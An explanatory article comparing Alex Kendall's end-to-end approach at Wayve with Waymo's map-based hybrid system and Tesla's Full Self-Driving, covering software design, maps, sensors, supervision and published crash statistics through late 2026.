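# Alex Kendall's comparisons of Wayve with Waymo and Tesla's Full Self-Driving

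## What do Wayve, Waymo and Tesla do differently, and what does Kendall mean by AV1.0 and AV2.0?

Alex Kendall is the co-founder and chief executive of Wayve, a London company that develops self-driving software and licenses it to carmakers and ride-hailing fleets. He is a New Zealander who started the company in 2017, the year he finished a doctorate in deep learning at the University of Cambridge, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters profile. His research there was in computer vision. He helped develop SegNet, a 2015 algorithm that labels each pixel of a driving scene by object type, according to the university's *Alumni stories*.

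Kendall often explains Wayve by contrasting it with two American rivals. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service. Tesla sells driving software called Full Self-Driving (FSD) in its own cars and runs a smaller taxi service. The three companies differ in how they build the software, whether the car needs a detailed map, which sensors it carries, who sells it, and whether a person has to watch the road. Kendall's labels AV1.0 and AV2.0 ("AV" for autonomous vehicle) cover the first three of these differences at once, which is a good part of why they confuse people.

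### A double-parked van

Suppose a car on a two-way city street comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane, beside a row of parked cars, with its hazard lights on. The car can pass only by crossing the center line. A human driver works out that the van isn't waiting in traffic, looks for oncoming vehicles and goes around.

In a modular stack, separate programs share that job, and engineers define what each program passes to the next. Hawke, E and colleagues (2021), in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, go through the usual stages one by one. (All four authors worked at Wayve, and Kendall is one of them.) For the van, the stages would run roughly like this:

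1. Sensing. Cameras, and usually radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses), record the street.
2. Localization. The software finds the car's position on an HD map, a detailed map of lanes, signs and road geometry that the company prepared before it opened a service in the area. Automotive Dive, a trade publication, describes Waymo's system as matching such maps with live sensor data. For the van, the map supplies the exact line of the lane and of the one beside it.
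3. Perception. A neural network turns the raw readings into a list of objects: one van, so many meters ahead, speed zero. The network learned to recognize vans from examples, but a person chose the categories and the properties that go with each. If nobody gave "van" an entry for hazard lights or an open rear door, that clue goes no further.
4. Prediction. Another component estimates what everyone will do next, including whether the van will move off and whether an oncoming cyclist will slow down.
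5. Behavior planning. Here engineers write rules. One might be: if the vehicle ahead has stood still for more than a few seconds, no red light explains it, and the oncoming lane is clear for a certain distance, the car may cross the center line.
6. Motion planning and control. The software computes a curve around the van with a set clearance and converts it into steering and braking.

Hawke and colleagues call modern perception extremely good and vehicle control relatively well understood, but they criticize the middle of this chain. A fixed list of categories can fail on something as ordinary as a pedestrian walking a bicycle. Prediction and planning also depend on each other. Whether the cyclist slows down depends partly on whether the car has begun to pull out, so a forecast made before the car has picked its move will always carry some error. They also liken the behavior planner to an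 expert system, an older kind of AI made of hand-written rules that works until a case comes up that nobody wrote a rule for. The van rule above would be wrong if the van were last in a queue at a closed rail crossing, so an engineer would add an exception, and later more exceptions for other cases.

In end-to-end learning, one system learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions, with no hand-written rules between stages. It takes in the camera images, any other sensor readings and the route, and outputs the path the car should follow. In the simplest version, the system trains on recordings of people driving, including many who met a stopped vehicle and got past it. Training adjusts the network until its output is close to what those drivers did. The network learns from the data how long to wait, how far to edge out for a better view and when to go, without anyone defining "double-parked"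 or setting a waiting time.

Wayve's model takes in tens of millions of numbers ten times a second, according to Ingenia's 2025 profile, *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. Yet an early version needed only 40 hours or less of driving, recorded by employees around Cambridge, to learn to drive around the block and respond correctly to traffic lights. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall gives an example of learned behavior similar to the van example. At turns where something blocked the view, the car nudged forward until the way was visible and then completed the turn. He calls this behavior emergent, meaning that no engineer had programmed it.

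People still choose the recordings, the training objective, the sensors and the tests in such a system. Hawke and colleagues say conventional control software can still follow the path, and they don't propose connecting a neural network directly to the steering. They also say a simpler backup system should bring the car to a safe halt when the network produces no clear decision.

The two designs also differ in how easily an engineer can diagnose a failure. If a modular car stays stuck behind the van, an engineer can inspect the output of each stage to find the faulty one. An end-to-end system doesn't provide these intermediate outputs by default. Hawke and colleagues listed this as an unsolved problem in 2021. They gave the example of a car that runs a red light, where the developer needs to know whether the network missed the light in bad weather or thought it governed another lane.

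### Kendall's two labels

Kendall defined both labels in the interview that the venture capital firm Sequoia published in November 2025. AV1.0 is his name for the classical robotics approach, in which engineers divide driving into perception, planning, mapping and control, build most of each part by hand, and rely on infrastructure such as HD maps. AV2.0 "replaces that stack with one end-to-end neural network" and puts the intelligence on board the car. Later in the interview, he said AV2.0 also meant doing without "a ton of overcooked hardware."

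So each label combines a way of building software with a position on maps and a position on hardware. Other combinations are possible. A company could train its software end to end and still use an HD map, or feed data from several lidars into one network. Kendall groups them this way because he thinks a sufficiently capable network shouldn't need the map or the expensive equipment. He may be right, but that is a prediction about what the network can do, and it doesn't follow from the definition of end-to-end learning.

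Kendall qualified the contrast soon after drawing it. He told Sequoia it was "maybe unfair to make that basic distinction" today, because any serious developer now uses deep learning in parts of the stack. He still sees hand-built interfaces between the learned parts, HD maps and "perhaps" a reliance on a lot of hardware in the older companies' systems. This changes what AV1.0 means. In Wayve's 2017 pitch to investors, the alternative to end-to-end learning was largely hand-engineered software. By 2025, it could be a chain of neural networks with interfaces designed by people. A car might use learned components to recognize a van, predict its movements and even choose a maneuver, and Kendall could still call it AV1.0 because a fixed list of objects passes between those components.

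The concession had a precedent. Hawke and colleagues had already distinguished a learned driver from a classical stack whose components use more and more learning, arguing that hand-made interfaces limit what a system can learn from data.

Their 2021 paper is the first full statement of the AV2.0 argument. They start by asking why self-driving cars had spread so little since the DARPA Urban Challenge of 2007, the robot-car contest from which the industry grew. They consider four explanations: safety engineering, the cost of each vehicle, regulation, and technical scalability. They set the first three aside fairly quickly, arguing that time and investment could solve the engineering problems, costs would fall with volume, and regulators had shown themselves willing. That leaves scalability, by which they mean how quickly the decision-making software can cope with new situations well enough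 to deploy. This ability is usually called generalization, which means driving well in places, vehicles or situations that were not in the training data.

The paper's evidence is indirect and includes no driving experiment. It cites a flurry of industry datasets and research on motion prediction since 2018 as a sign that the bottleneck lies there. It also argues by analogy with GPT-3, a language model, and with the game-playing systems MuZero and AlphaStar, where learning from data had succeeded on problems too complex for hand-made features. Its strongest claim is that a learned system should transfer to a new place with relative ease, and that "no classical AV stack can do this." When the paper was written, it was fair to say the technology had not scaled easily. Waymo's expansion to about a dozen cities came mostly in the two years before mid-2026, according to Claims Journal.

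In remarks that the University of Cambridge published in 2022, Kendall named lidar, along with HD maps and rules, as a hurdle to scale. But he later said in the Sequoia interview that Wayve trains on cars with lidar as well as on camera-only cars.

### Who has to watch the road

Neither label settles whether a person must be ready to take over, and comparisons between the three companies easily slip on this point.

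In supervised driving, the software drives while a person watches and must be ready to take over. If the car swings out around the van into the path of a bus, that person has to brake. Wayve's public rides in London, which began on Uber's app in September 2026, are supervised. A licensed driver stays behind the wheel, and the city's transport authority approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). The FSD that Tesla sells to car owners is also supervised. It has 1.7 million paying users worldwide, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on Tesla's December 2026 shareholder meeting.

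Eyes-off driving means the software drives under stated conditions, such as on a highway in clear weather, and the person in the driver's seat doesn't have to watch the road. Kendall says that at this level the maker is liable for the drive and the owner can use the time for other things. The software must then either handle a problem on the road itself or hand over control early enough for the person to look up and understand what is happening. Kendall told Sequoia that Wayve was developing eyes-off products with carmakers.

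A driverless car has nobody behind the wheel ready to take over. If it gets stuck behind the van, it stays there until the software finds a way past or somebody helps remotely. Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, depends on such help. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, says that staff connect to a stranded Cybercab and drive it like a radio-controlled car, according to a CNBC report relayed in 凤凰网's *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (2026). Waymo's public service is also driverless, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced its opening to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa in October 2026. According to a monitoring site cited in Condon's *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* (2026), Waymo had more than 4,000 vehicles without safety drivers in 14 cities that September, and Tesla had more than 200 in six.

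The same company can work at more than one level, as Tesla and Waymo do. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes how Waymo starts in a new place by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel. Kendall told Sequoia that Wayve had driven in more than 500 cities in 2025, but Waymo's count of 14 includes only cities where its cars run with no safety driver, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

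### The three companies in late 2026

Waymo is the hardest of the three to classify in the first row of the table below. *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a model that engineers can train end to end but that also produces structured descriptions of objects and road layout, and Claims Journal reports that Waymo still uses coded rules. Tesla is easier to classify because it scrapped its old code for an end-to-end design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The sensor count for Waymo's sixth-generation system comes from Waymo (2024).

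| | Wayve | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software training | End-to-end learning | End-to-end learning plus structured outputs and coded rules | End-to-end learning |
| Maps | No HD map | HD map | Claims Journal groups Tesla with Wayve, apart from developers that rely on HD maps |
| Sensors | Depends on the vehicle: cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar | 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars (sixth generation) | Cameras only |
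| Who owns or sells the vehicle | Carmakers sell the cars; Wayve licenses the software | Waymo runs its own taxi fleet | Tesla sells its own cars and runs its own taxis |
| Does a person supervise? | Yes, on the London rides | No in the public service; yes during early testing in a new city | Yes in customers' cars; no in its driverless taxis |

Tesla's entry for maps has the weakest evidence in the table because it rests on a reporter's grouping, not a Tesla document. Even if Tesla uses no HD map, it still has to prepare for local conditions. Musk told shareholders that Tesla widens its taxi area cautiously because it has to confirm that the software can handle especially dangerous intersections and complicated rail crossings. The ownership entry may soon be out of date, as Tesla planned to sell a small number of Cybercabs in December 2026.

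## What does Kendall object to in Waymo's approach, and how does Waymo answer?

Kendall's main objection is that Waymo's approach is slow to expand to new places. Waymo has to map a city's streets before opening a service there, then keep the map current. Its engineers also have to maintain any interfaces and rules they built by hand, and adjust them for local road customs. Kendall believes Wayve can enter new markets quickly because it skips this work, according to the Reuters profile in Claims Journal.

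Kendall also argues that driving software must handle situations it has never encountered, because nobody can record every rare scene in advance or write a rule for each one. He told Sequoia Capital that every drive brings something new, and gave an example from that day. A road worker was rolling out something like a carpet at a pedestrian crossing but didn't intend to step into the road, and the car had to work out whether it could pass without yielding. Kendall argues that software that can handle such scenes in one city should manage most of the next city too.

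Kendall's example of the wrong approach is Phoenix, where Waymo opened its public service in 2020. He said that self-driving "put in a ton of infrastructure and expensive hardware to make it work" there, and that such narrow applications would have "limited runway." He didn't name the company, but he fairly clearly meant Waymo.

The arguments about maps and rare situations are independent. The first is about the cost of opening a city, and the second is about the driving software. A car with an HD map can still reason about a rare situation, such as a man with a carpet.

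Kendall also objects to combining learned and rules-based systems. He told Sequoia that many people in the industry now accept end-to-end learning but want it with "hard constraints" or "safety guarantees." He thinks the combination can often produce "the worst of both worlds or just add cost and complexity." He gave no example, but one can imagine a network that finds a good way around a double-parked van but is blocked by a rigid rule about the center line. The car would be stuck, and the engineers would still have to prove that the network was safe.

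### Five hundred cities, with a person watching

Wayve's best evidence is a 2025 tour in which its cars drove 1.45 million kilometers across 500 cities, many of them new to the cars, with only the standard navigation maps a person might use. Ostrovsky (2026) reported the tour for TIME in *Wayve Wants to Take On Waymo*.

Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) gives more detail on the first 90 cities. Wayve used one model in all of them and did not retrain it for any region. The cars logged more than 10,000 hours, half of them in dense urban areas. Wayve's test fleet had never deployed the system in 62% of the cities. For 47% of the 90 cities, Wayve had sparse data from carmakers or other outside partners, and for 14%, or about 13 cities, it had no data.

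That last figure affects how to read Wayve's later announcement, in February 2026, that it had driven "zero-shot" in over 500 cities (Wayve, 2026). In machine learning, the term usually means that a model attempts a task without having trained on examples of it. If the first 90 cities are typical, only a minority of the 500 meet that definition. For the rest, "zero-shot" must mean something looser, such as no retraining for that city.

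A person supervised the driving throughout. In its post on the 90 cities, Wayve counts hours, places and conditions, but the text gives no crash rate and no figure for how often the supervisor had to take over. Without that second figure, an outsider can't tell whether the car drove itself all day or needed the supervisor every few minutes. The tour is still good evidence that one model can drive sensibly on unfamiliar roads without an HD map, which is what Kendall most needs to show against the claim that a car can't drive itself at all without one.

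Wayve's tour of about 900,000 miles would provide very little evidence about driverless safety even if Wayve published a perfect record. By the benchmark Waymo uses, human drivers on surface streets in its cities are involved in about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would expect about 0.19 such crashes over the whole tour, and a driver three times as dangerous would still have a better-than-even chance of finishing without one. To show with 95% confidence that a system beats the benchmark, a company would need roughly 14 million miles without such a crash, about 16 times the length of the tour. Those miles would also have to be driverless, because a supervisor who brakes in time prevents crashes that should count against the system.

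Wayve's other result concerns its move from Britain to the United States. At first the model had no experience of driving on the right, and it did poorly. It improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American data, and a further 400 hours brought a 40-fold improvement, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. Wayve collected all 500 hours in eight weeks. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that the company needed hundreds of hours of data to get "within 10 percent of our frontier performance." That figure compares Wayve's American driving only with the company's own best performance, so judging how safe it was would also require knowing how safe the British driving was.

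Wayve divides driving into safety, flow (how smooth the ride is) and utility (navigation, road signs and local rules). Kendall said that safety and flow were almost the same in every country, but acknowledged that utility needed new learning. In the US, the model learned to turn right at a red light, and in Germany it had to stop doing that while still driving on the right. He said each new market takes far less data than the last. So Wayve, like Waymo, prepares for new places, but it does so country by country, with training data instead of a map.

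### How Waymo defends its maps

Waymo disputes how burdensome mapping is. A spokesperson told Ostrovsky that the detailed initial map of a new service area takes "weeks," and that Waymo's cars already drive themselves through some unmapped areas, such as construction zones. Those weeks add up for a company that wants hundreds of cities, but they hardly explain why Waymo needed more than a decade to reach a dozen.

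Waymo gave its fuller defense in August 2026 in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, by Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software. He calls the map a "prior," a statistical term for what one believes before seeing new evidence. The car uses the map as another input alongside its sensors, and it helps most in poor visibility and on complicated roads. Because the permanent layout is already known, the computer can focus its processing on what has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Thirumalai says that an AI-driven mapping system keeps the maps up to date, and that the maps speed up validation, the work of proving the car is ready, so that the service can be driverless from a customer's first trip.

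Validation probably takes Waymo longer than mapping. To prepare for London, Waymo tested its cars on a closed course, had local professionals drive them for tens of thousands of miles, and used that mileage to train the software in a simulated London. It then let the cars drive themselves, with specialists at the wheel, in April 2026. Most of this work would still be needed without an HD map.

According to Wayve (2026), its Uber rides covered all of London except the airports from the first day, which is the breadth Kendall promises. The rides also began with a driver on board. A map-free system can start supervised driving sooner, but Wayve has yet to show that it can reach driverless operation sooner.

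### A learned model with a separate check

Waymo's answer on software is that it has already adopted most of what Kendall recommends. In its December 2025 post, Waymo describes a "foundation model," a large network that serves as the base for several tasks, with three main parts:

- The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time and reacts quickly.
- The driving VLM, a vision-language model built with Google's Gemini, works more slowly and interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, this part can prompt the car to turn around anyway.
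- The world decoder takes in both results, predicts what other road users will do, and generates the path for the car.

During training, the error in the final output passes back through all three parts, so they are adjusted to work together. The encoder can learn to pass on information about a van's hazard lights if it helps predict good driving, even if no engineer thought to list it. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo said in an interview quoted by Understanding AI that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, and that a system with several modules can qualify.

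People and programs can also read the model's structured descriptions of objects and road layout, so an engineer who knows what was in a scene can test whether the encoder found all of it.

While the car drives, a separate validation layer also checks the model's proposed path before the car follows it. The layer compares the path with physical limits and traffic law and looks for a risk of collision. If the model proposes to swing out around the double-parked van, the layer would check whether the car can make the curve at that speed and whether an oncoming cyclist will be in the way. If the path fails, the layer acts as what Waymo calls a "hard backstop," though neither post explains what the car does next. The idea is attractive because spotting a bad plan, such as a path that runs into a cyclist, is easier than making a good one.

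Waymo's checking layer will not reject a path toward a cyclist it has failed to detect. Waymo calls the layer independent, but according to its December account, the world decoder also supplies signals for validating the path, so the planner and the checker may share some mistakes. A checker made only of fixed rules would be open to Kendall's charge of brittleness. Waymo says its layer is AI-based and uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. That should make the layer more flexible, but it also makes it harder to inspect.

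In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Thirumalai said Waymo keeps the extra layer because it tried the same tools as its rivals and concluded that a purely end-to-end system falls short of its safety standard at the size of its service. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, had earlier told Understanding AI that a single undivided network is an easy way to start but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy. Neither executive gave test results to support these claims. Axios lists Wayve among the companies taking a more purely end-to-end approach. It also noted that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favor a company with years of driverless data.

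Waymo no longer fits the AV1.0 label as Kendall used it in his 2017 pitch, where it meant a largely hand-engineered system. It partly fits the looser sense he gave Sequoia, since it keeps its HD maps, some coded rules and a good deal of hardware. Kendall's main criticism was of the hand-built interface, which Waymo has mostly replaced with learned signals. Thirumalai attacks the old design in Kendall's terms, as "modular spaghetti" resting on "brittle human priors." Waymo is better described as an end-to-end trained system that still uses a map and whose output can be vetoed. Kendall warned about this kind of hybrid, so his "worst of both worlds" objection still applies.

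Wayve's system may not be purely end-to-end either. An Understanding AI article cites a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram of its model, and a 2024 Wayve post about an "Emergency Reflex" that could take in extra sensor data. Its writer couldn't find out how the subsystem works, but suspected that both camps exaggerate their differences. He expected Wayve to add more parts that it can test separately as it nears commercial use.

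### Waymo's driverless record

If hybrids really gave the worst of both worlds, one would expect it to show on the road. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, a third of them in Phoenix, the city that Kendall chose as his example of limited runway. The company compares its crashes with those of average human drivers over the same distance:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
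|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

In the top row, Waymo had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo's figures come from the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, and the human figures come from police records for the same cities, weighted toward the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. The benchmark excludes freeways. Waymo raises the human figure for injuries to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. It doesn't adjust the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments. The company concedes that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists.

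An outside study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found a smaller effect in the same direction. The three researchers worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read the narrative of each reported crash from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about it. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

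The researchers acknowledge that the judgments about which crashes to count were subjective. The main result is based on 64 crashes, and Waymo supplied the mileage. The study also excludes freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that many of the cars were empty, which lowers the injury rate because there are fewer people to hurt. A crash rate also doesn't include stalled cars that block intersections.

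Even with these caveats, this is much stronger evidence of driverless safety than Wayve has. It doesn't settle the technical argument, because it measures the combined effect of the map, the sensors, the model, the validation layer and Waymo's choice of streets. It doesn't show how the same cars would do without the map, or whether a purer system with as much driverless experience would do as well.

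### The "black box"

Critics of end-to-end learning have told Kendall since 2017 that nobody can see why such a system does what it does. He told Sequoia Capital that this was probably a reasonable objection five or ten years ago but no longer is, because engineers now have good tools for studying how these networks reason. But he thinks it "naive" to expect a complex intelligent machine to be strictly interpretable, with someone able to point to the single line of code behind an outcome. He says the better way to understand such a machine is through data.

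One of Kendall's tools is language. Wayve's Lingo model can drive and answer questions about the risks it detects, and Kendall imagines engineers or regulators questioning it after an odd maneuver. This would be useful, but a fluent explanation doesn't prove what caused the maneuver. The model's explanation could cite a cyclist when something else in the image had made the car slow down. Wayve's demonstrations of this question-answering in late 2025 also ran outside the car, because the computers in current vehicles were too small.

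Kendall sounds closer to Waymo on safety than the slogans suggest. He told Sequoia that the system has to be "safe by design," and that "we can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away." Nine months later, Thirumalai warned Axios that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate." Both men want an architecture that limits the harm from hallucinations. Kendall wants it to remain data-driven from end to end, while Waymo wants a separate layer that can reject the model's output.

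Wayve's version is a safety map, which is unrelated to an HD map. Claims Journal reports that Wayve's driving engine produces a picture of the unfolding traffic situation and identifies safe paths through it. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, argues that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" when something unforeseen happens, whereas human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious. That is a fair description of good drivers, but whether a network reliably becomes cautious in a situation it has never encountered still needs proof, and supervised mileage is a poor way to get it.

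Kendall doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Waymo's August post. His remarks to Sequoia about hard constraints, made the previous November, are the nearest thing to an answer.

Nissan, a Wayve customer, shares some of the doubt. It plans to put the system in its Elgrand van in Japan by March 2028. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls the system the "most advanced" but finds it "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions." His view carries weight because he has a reason to want the product to work. His team is still assessing it.

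Two academics whom Reuters consulted for the same article declined to pick a winner. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, agrees with Kendall that end-to-end models should be quicker to develop and deploy, but would not call either technology safer. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University regards Wayve's way of handling unusual situations as one of several approaches that may succeed. He expects safe driverless deployment across the United States to take at least another decade, and thinks it will probably need inventions that neither company has made yet.

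## Did Tesla's move to end-to-end learning prove Kendall right?

In 2023, Tesla announced that it would switch FSD to end-to-end learning, the approach Kendall had promoted since 2017. Kendall had met Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, a couple of years earlier, and by his account Musk "didn't believe end-to-end learning was going to work." He told the story in October 2023 on the Sifted podcast, in *Wayve’s Alex Kendall on autonomous vehicles, embodied AI and Elon Musk's U-turns*, and called Tesla's change of course "vindicating for me." *Telling Elon Musk ‘I told you so’ over Tesla’s autonomous-driving pivot* (Mollman, 2025), a Fortune article that also quotes the podcast, reports that by May 2025 he had softened the word to "gratifying." At Fortune's event in London, Kendall joked that saying "I told you so" would make "a fun Twitter post one day," but said Wayve would stay humble for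 now.

Kendall is the source for what Musk said at that meeting, and the story flatters his company. If his account is right, Musk doubted that the method would work at all, and Tesla's cars have since shown that it can. Tesla's switch does not prove the harder claims that end-to-end learning beats a modular stack or that it is safe enough without a driver.

### What changed in FSD version 12

Tesla's earlier FSD system used neural networks to find vehicles, lanes and traffic lights in the camera images, but engineers had written most of the planning code that decided how to respond to them. Journalists, including Mollman, often call this system "rules-based," a label that fits only the planning code. Its modular design with learned perception is close to what Kendall now means by AV1.0.

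Version 12 reached customers in early 2024. Tesla said in the release notes that a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for driving on city streets.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, later explained the change at a conference. According to Understanding AI, he said Tesla had used a modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug," but "codifying human values was really difficult." By values he presumably meant trade-offs, such as how long to wait behind a double-parked van before taking the risk of going around it. Kendall and his co-authors had made much the same complaint about hand-written planners in 2021, so Tesla had come to accept one of his main arguments as well as his method.

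### Who had the idea

End-to-end driving is much older than Wayve. In 1989, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a small neural network that turned camera and rangefinder readings into a steering direction for a van. In 2016, engineers at Nvidia trained a larger network to steer from camera images, using less than a hundred hours of human driving. Both systems only steered, so they did not handle most of what makes city traffic hard.

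Wayve's claim to priority is that it bet everything on end-to-end learning while most of the industry rejected it. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that in hundreds of meetings, people had called the approach unsafe or impossible to interpret, or hadn't heard of it. In 2018, Wayve put its first world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, on the road. The model had only 100,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and Wayve used it as an internal simulator to train the driving software by reinforcement learning.

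None of this shows that Tesla got the idea from Wayve. Sifted's description of the podcast presents Musk as following Wayve's approach, and a 2025 Engineering New Zealand profile of Kendall lists Tesla among the rivals now taking the AV2.0 route. Tesla did adopt end-to-end learning after Wayve, but its engineers could have got the idea from research that was available to everyone.

Sequoia's interviewer suggested that Kendall's view had gone from contrarian to consensus in two or three years, and asked whether Tesla's FSD 12 had caused the change. Without mentioning Tesla, Kendall credited large language models, which he said had "opened up the market's mind," and then Wayve's expansion from central London to Europe, Japan and North America.

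### It works in a product

Tesla has shown that end-to-end learning can work in a product that people pay for. Customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with supervised FSD in 2025, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety studies the company compiled to support requests for regulatory exemptions. A method that didn't work could hardly have been used for that many miles in ordinary traffic, even with drivers supervising it.

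Kendall's strongest claim to being right is about end-to-end learning, although the proof came from Tesla rather than Wayve. When he gave the Sifted interview, no carmaker had announced plans to put Wayve's software in its cars. Nissan became the first in April 2025.

### Whether it beats a modular stack

The cleanest test would be to run the old and new versions of FSD in the same cars on the same roads. Tesla's engineers presumably did something like this before they discarded the old code, but the collision study in Tesla's exemption dossier compares FSD with people driving Teslas by hand. That comparison can't show how much of any improvement came from the new architecture rather than from more data or better computers.

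Without such a test, Tesla's decision deserves some weight as evidence that Kendall was right. Tesla had spent years on its old code and had good reason to keep it if it drove as well as the end-to-end system. Its switch is therefore more persuasive than support from a company that had favored end-to-end learning from the start.

Still, Tesla and Wayve both watched language models succeed, so their agreement may owe more to that example than to separate discoveries about driving. Both companies also have a financial motive. Understanding AI points out that the story of a radically new approach inspired by the leading AI labs appeals to investors, who gave Wayve $1 billion and whose optimism about self-driving has lifted Tesla's share price.

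If Kendall counts Tesla's move to end-to-end learning as evidence for his view, he also has to count the cases where rivals disagree with him. Waymo adopted end-to-end training but kept separate modules and a checking layer, and Tesla still rejects his view that a car may need more than cameras. The industry's choices support training the parts of a driving system jointly, but not yet removing every other safeguard.

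Waymo, which has the more modular design, leads Tesla in driverless mileage. In October 2026, Musk declared that the race against Waymo "was never a real contest" after Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin in one week with no safety monitor aboard, compared with a weekly average of 406,000 for Waymo. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) points out that the Waymo figure was an average for April to June, so Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's average over a quarter. Across the United States, Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in that quarter, about seven times Tesla's best week. Waymo started years earlier and uses more sensors, so its lead doesn't prove that its architecture is better, but it does make it hard to argue that a modular design holds a company back.

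### Driving without a person

Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and human monitors aboard. Tesla reported 14 crashes to regulators in about eight months (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). It later removed the monitors from some cars, and on September 3, 2026, it sent out dozens of Cybercabs (Condon, *'A Storm of Cybercabs'*, 2026). Wayve had opened its London service a few hours earlier, but with a driver behind the wheel (The Information, *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*). Of the two companies, therefore, only Tesla, which Kendall says once doubted end-to-end learning, is testing it without a driver.

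Tesla's early safety claims rested on very little driving. In July 2026, Elluswamy cited 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). Live in the Future calculated in *A Human Driver Had a 35% Chance of the Same Result* that Tesla needed almost three times that distance before a clean record would mean much.

Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, released by October, covered 3.1 million miles with no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, according to an AI-written summary on the Chinese news site DoNews. Human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes over that distance, by the same summary's estimate. If both figures are right, luck probably doesn't explain the record, because a driver expected to have nine such crashes has roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of having none.

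There are reasons for caution, even if the summary is accurate:

- The total includes driving in California. A month earlier, Condon had placed Tesla's driverless cars only in Texas and Florida, so some of the miles may have had a person aboard.
- The taxis run from 6 a.m. to midnight, which spares them the hours when drunk and tired drivers are most common.
- At Waymo's rate of injury crashes, one would expect about two over 3.1 million miles, with a one-in-eight chance of none. Tesla's record can't show which company is safer.
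- Serious crashes are much rarer. By the human benchmark that Waymo uses, an average driver would have about an even chance of covering the distance without one.

On December 2, Tesla announced a much larger total of 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla hadn't made clear whether this included supervised driving. Reaching that total from 3.1 million in mid-October would take more than a million miles a week, about twice Tesla's best week at that time, so either the fleet grew very quickly or the company counted more broadly. Even 10 million driverless miles without a serious crash would be fewer than the roughly 14 million needed to show that the cars beat the human benchmark.

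Cybercabs were in eight crashes in the two months after their launch, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report. Four happened in driverless taxi service, at no more than about 5 miles per hour. The two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver aboard. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) argues that robotaxi crashes are rising faster than mileage and points to five interventions by remote operators. With so few crashes, a trend over a few months could easily be noise, but the interventions matter because the service is sold as driverless.

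### The supervised record

Tesla has far more data from customers' cars. According to its exemption dossier, the rate of major collisions with supervised FSD is 40 to 69% lower than for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. That is a fairer comparison than one with the average American car, which is more than 12 years old. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman mentions the age gap and dismisses the November 2025 document in which Tesla claimed seven times fewer major collisions as "marketing puffery."

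Neither comparison shows how FSD would perform alone, because both measure the software together with a driver who can brake. Owners may also switch it on mainly where the driving is easy. Tesla concedes that its method relies on unavoidable assumptions that could skew the national average in either direction. The count may also miss some of the worst crashes. According to a letter to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published by Senator Markey's office, Tesla receives no data when a crash destroys the car's communications equipment.

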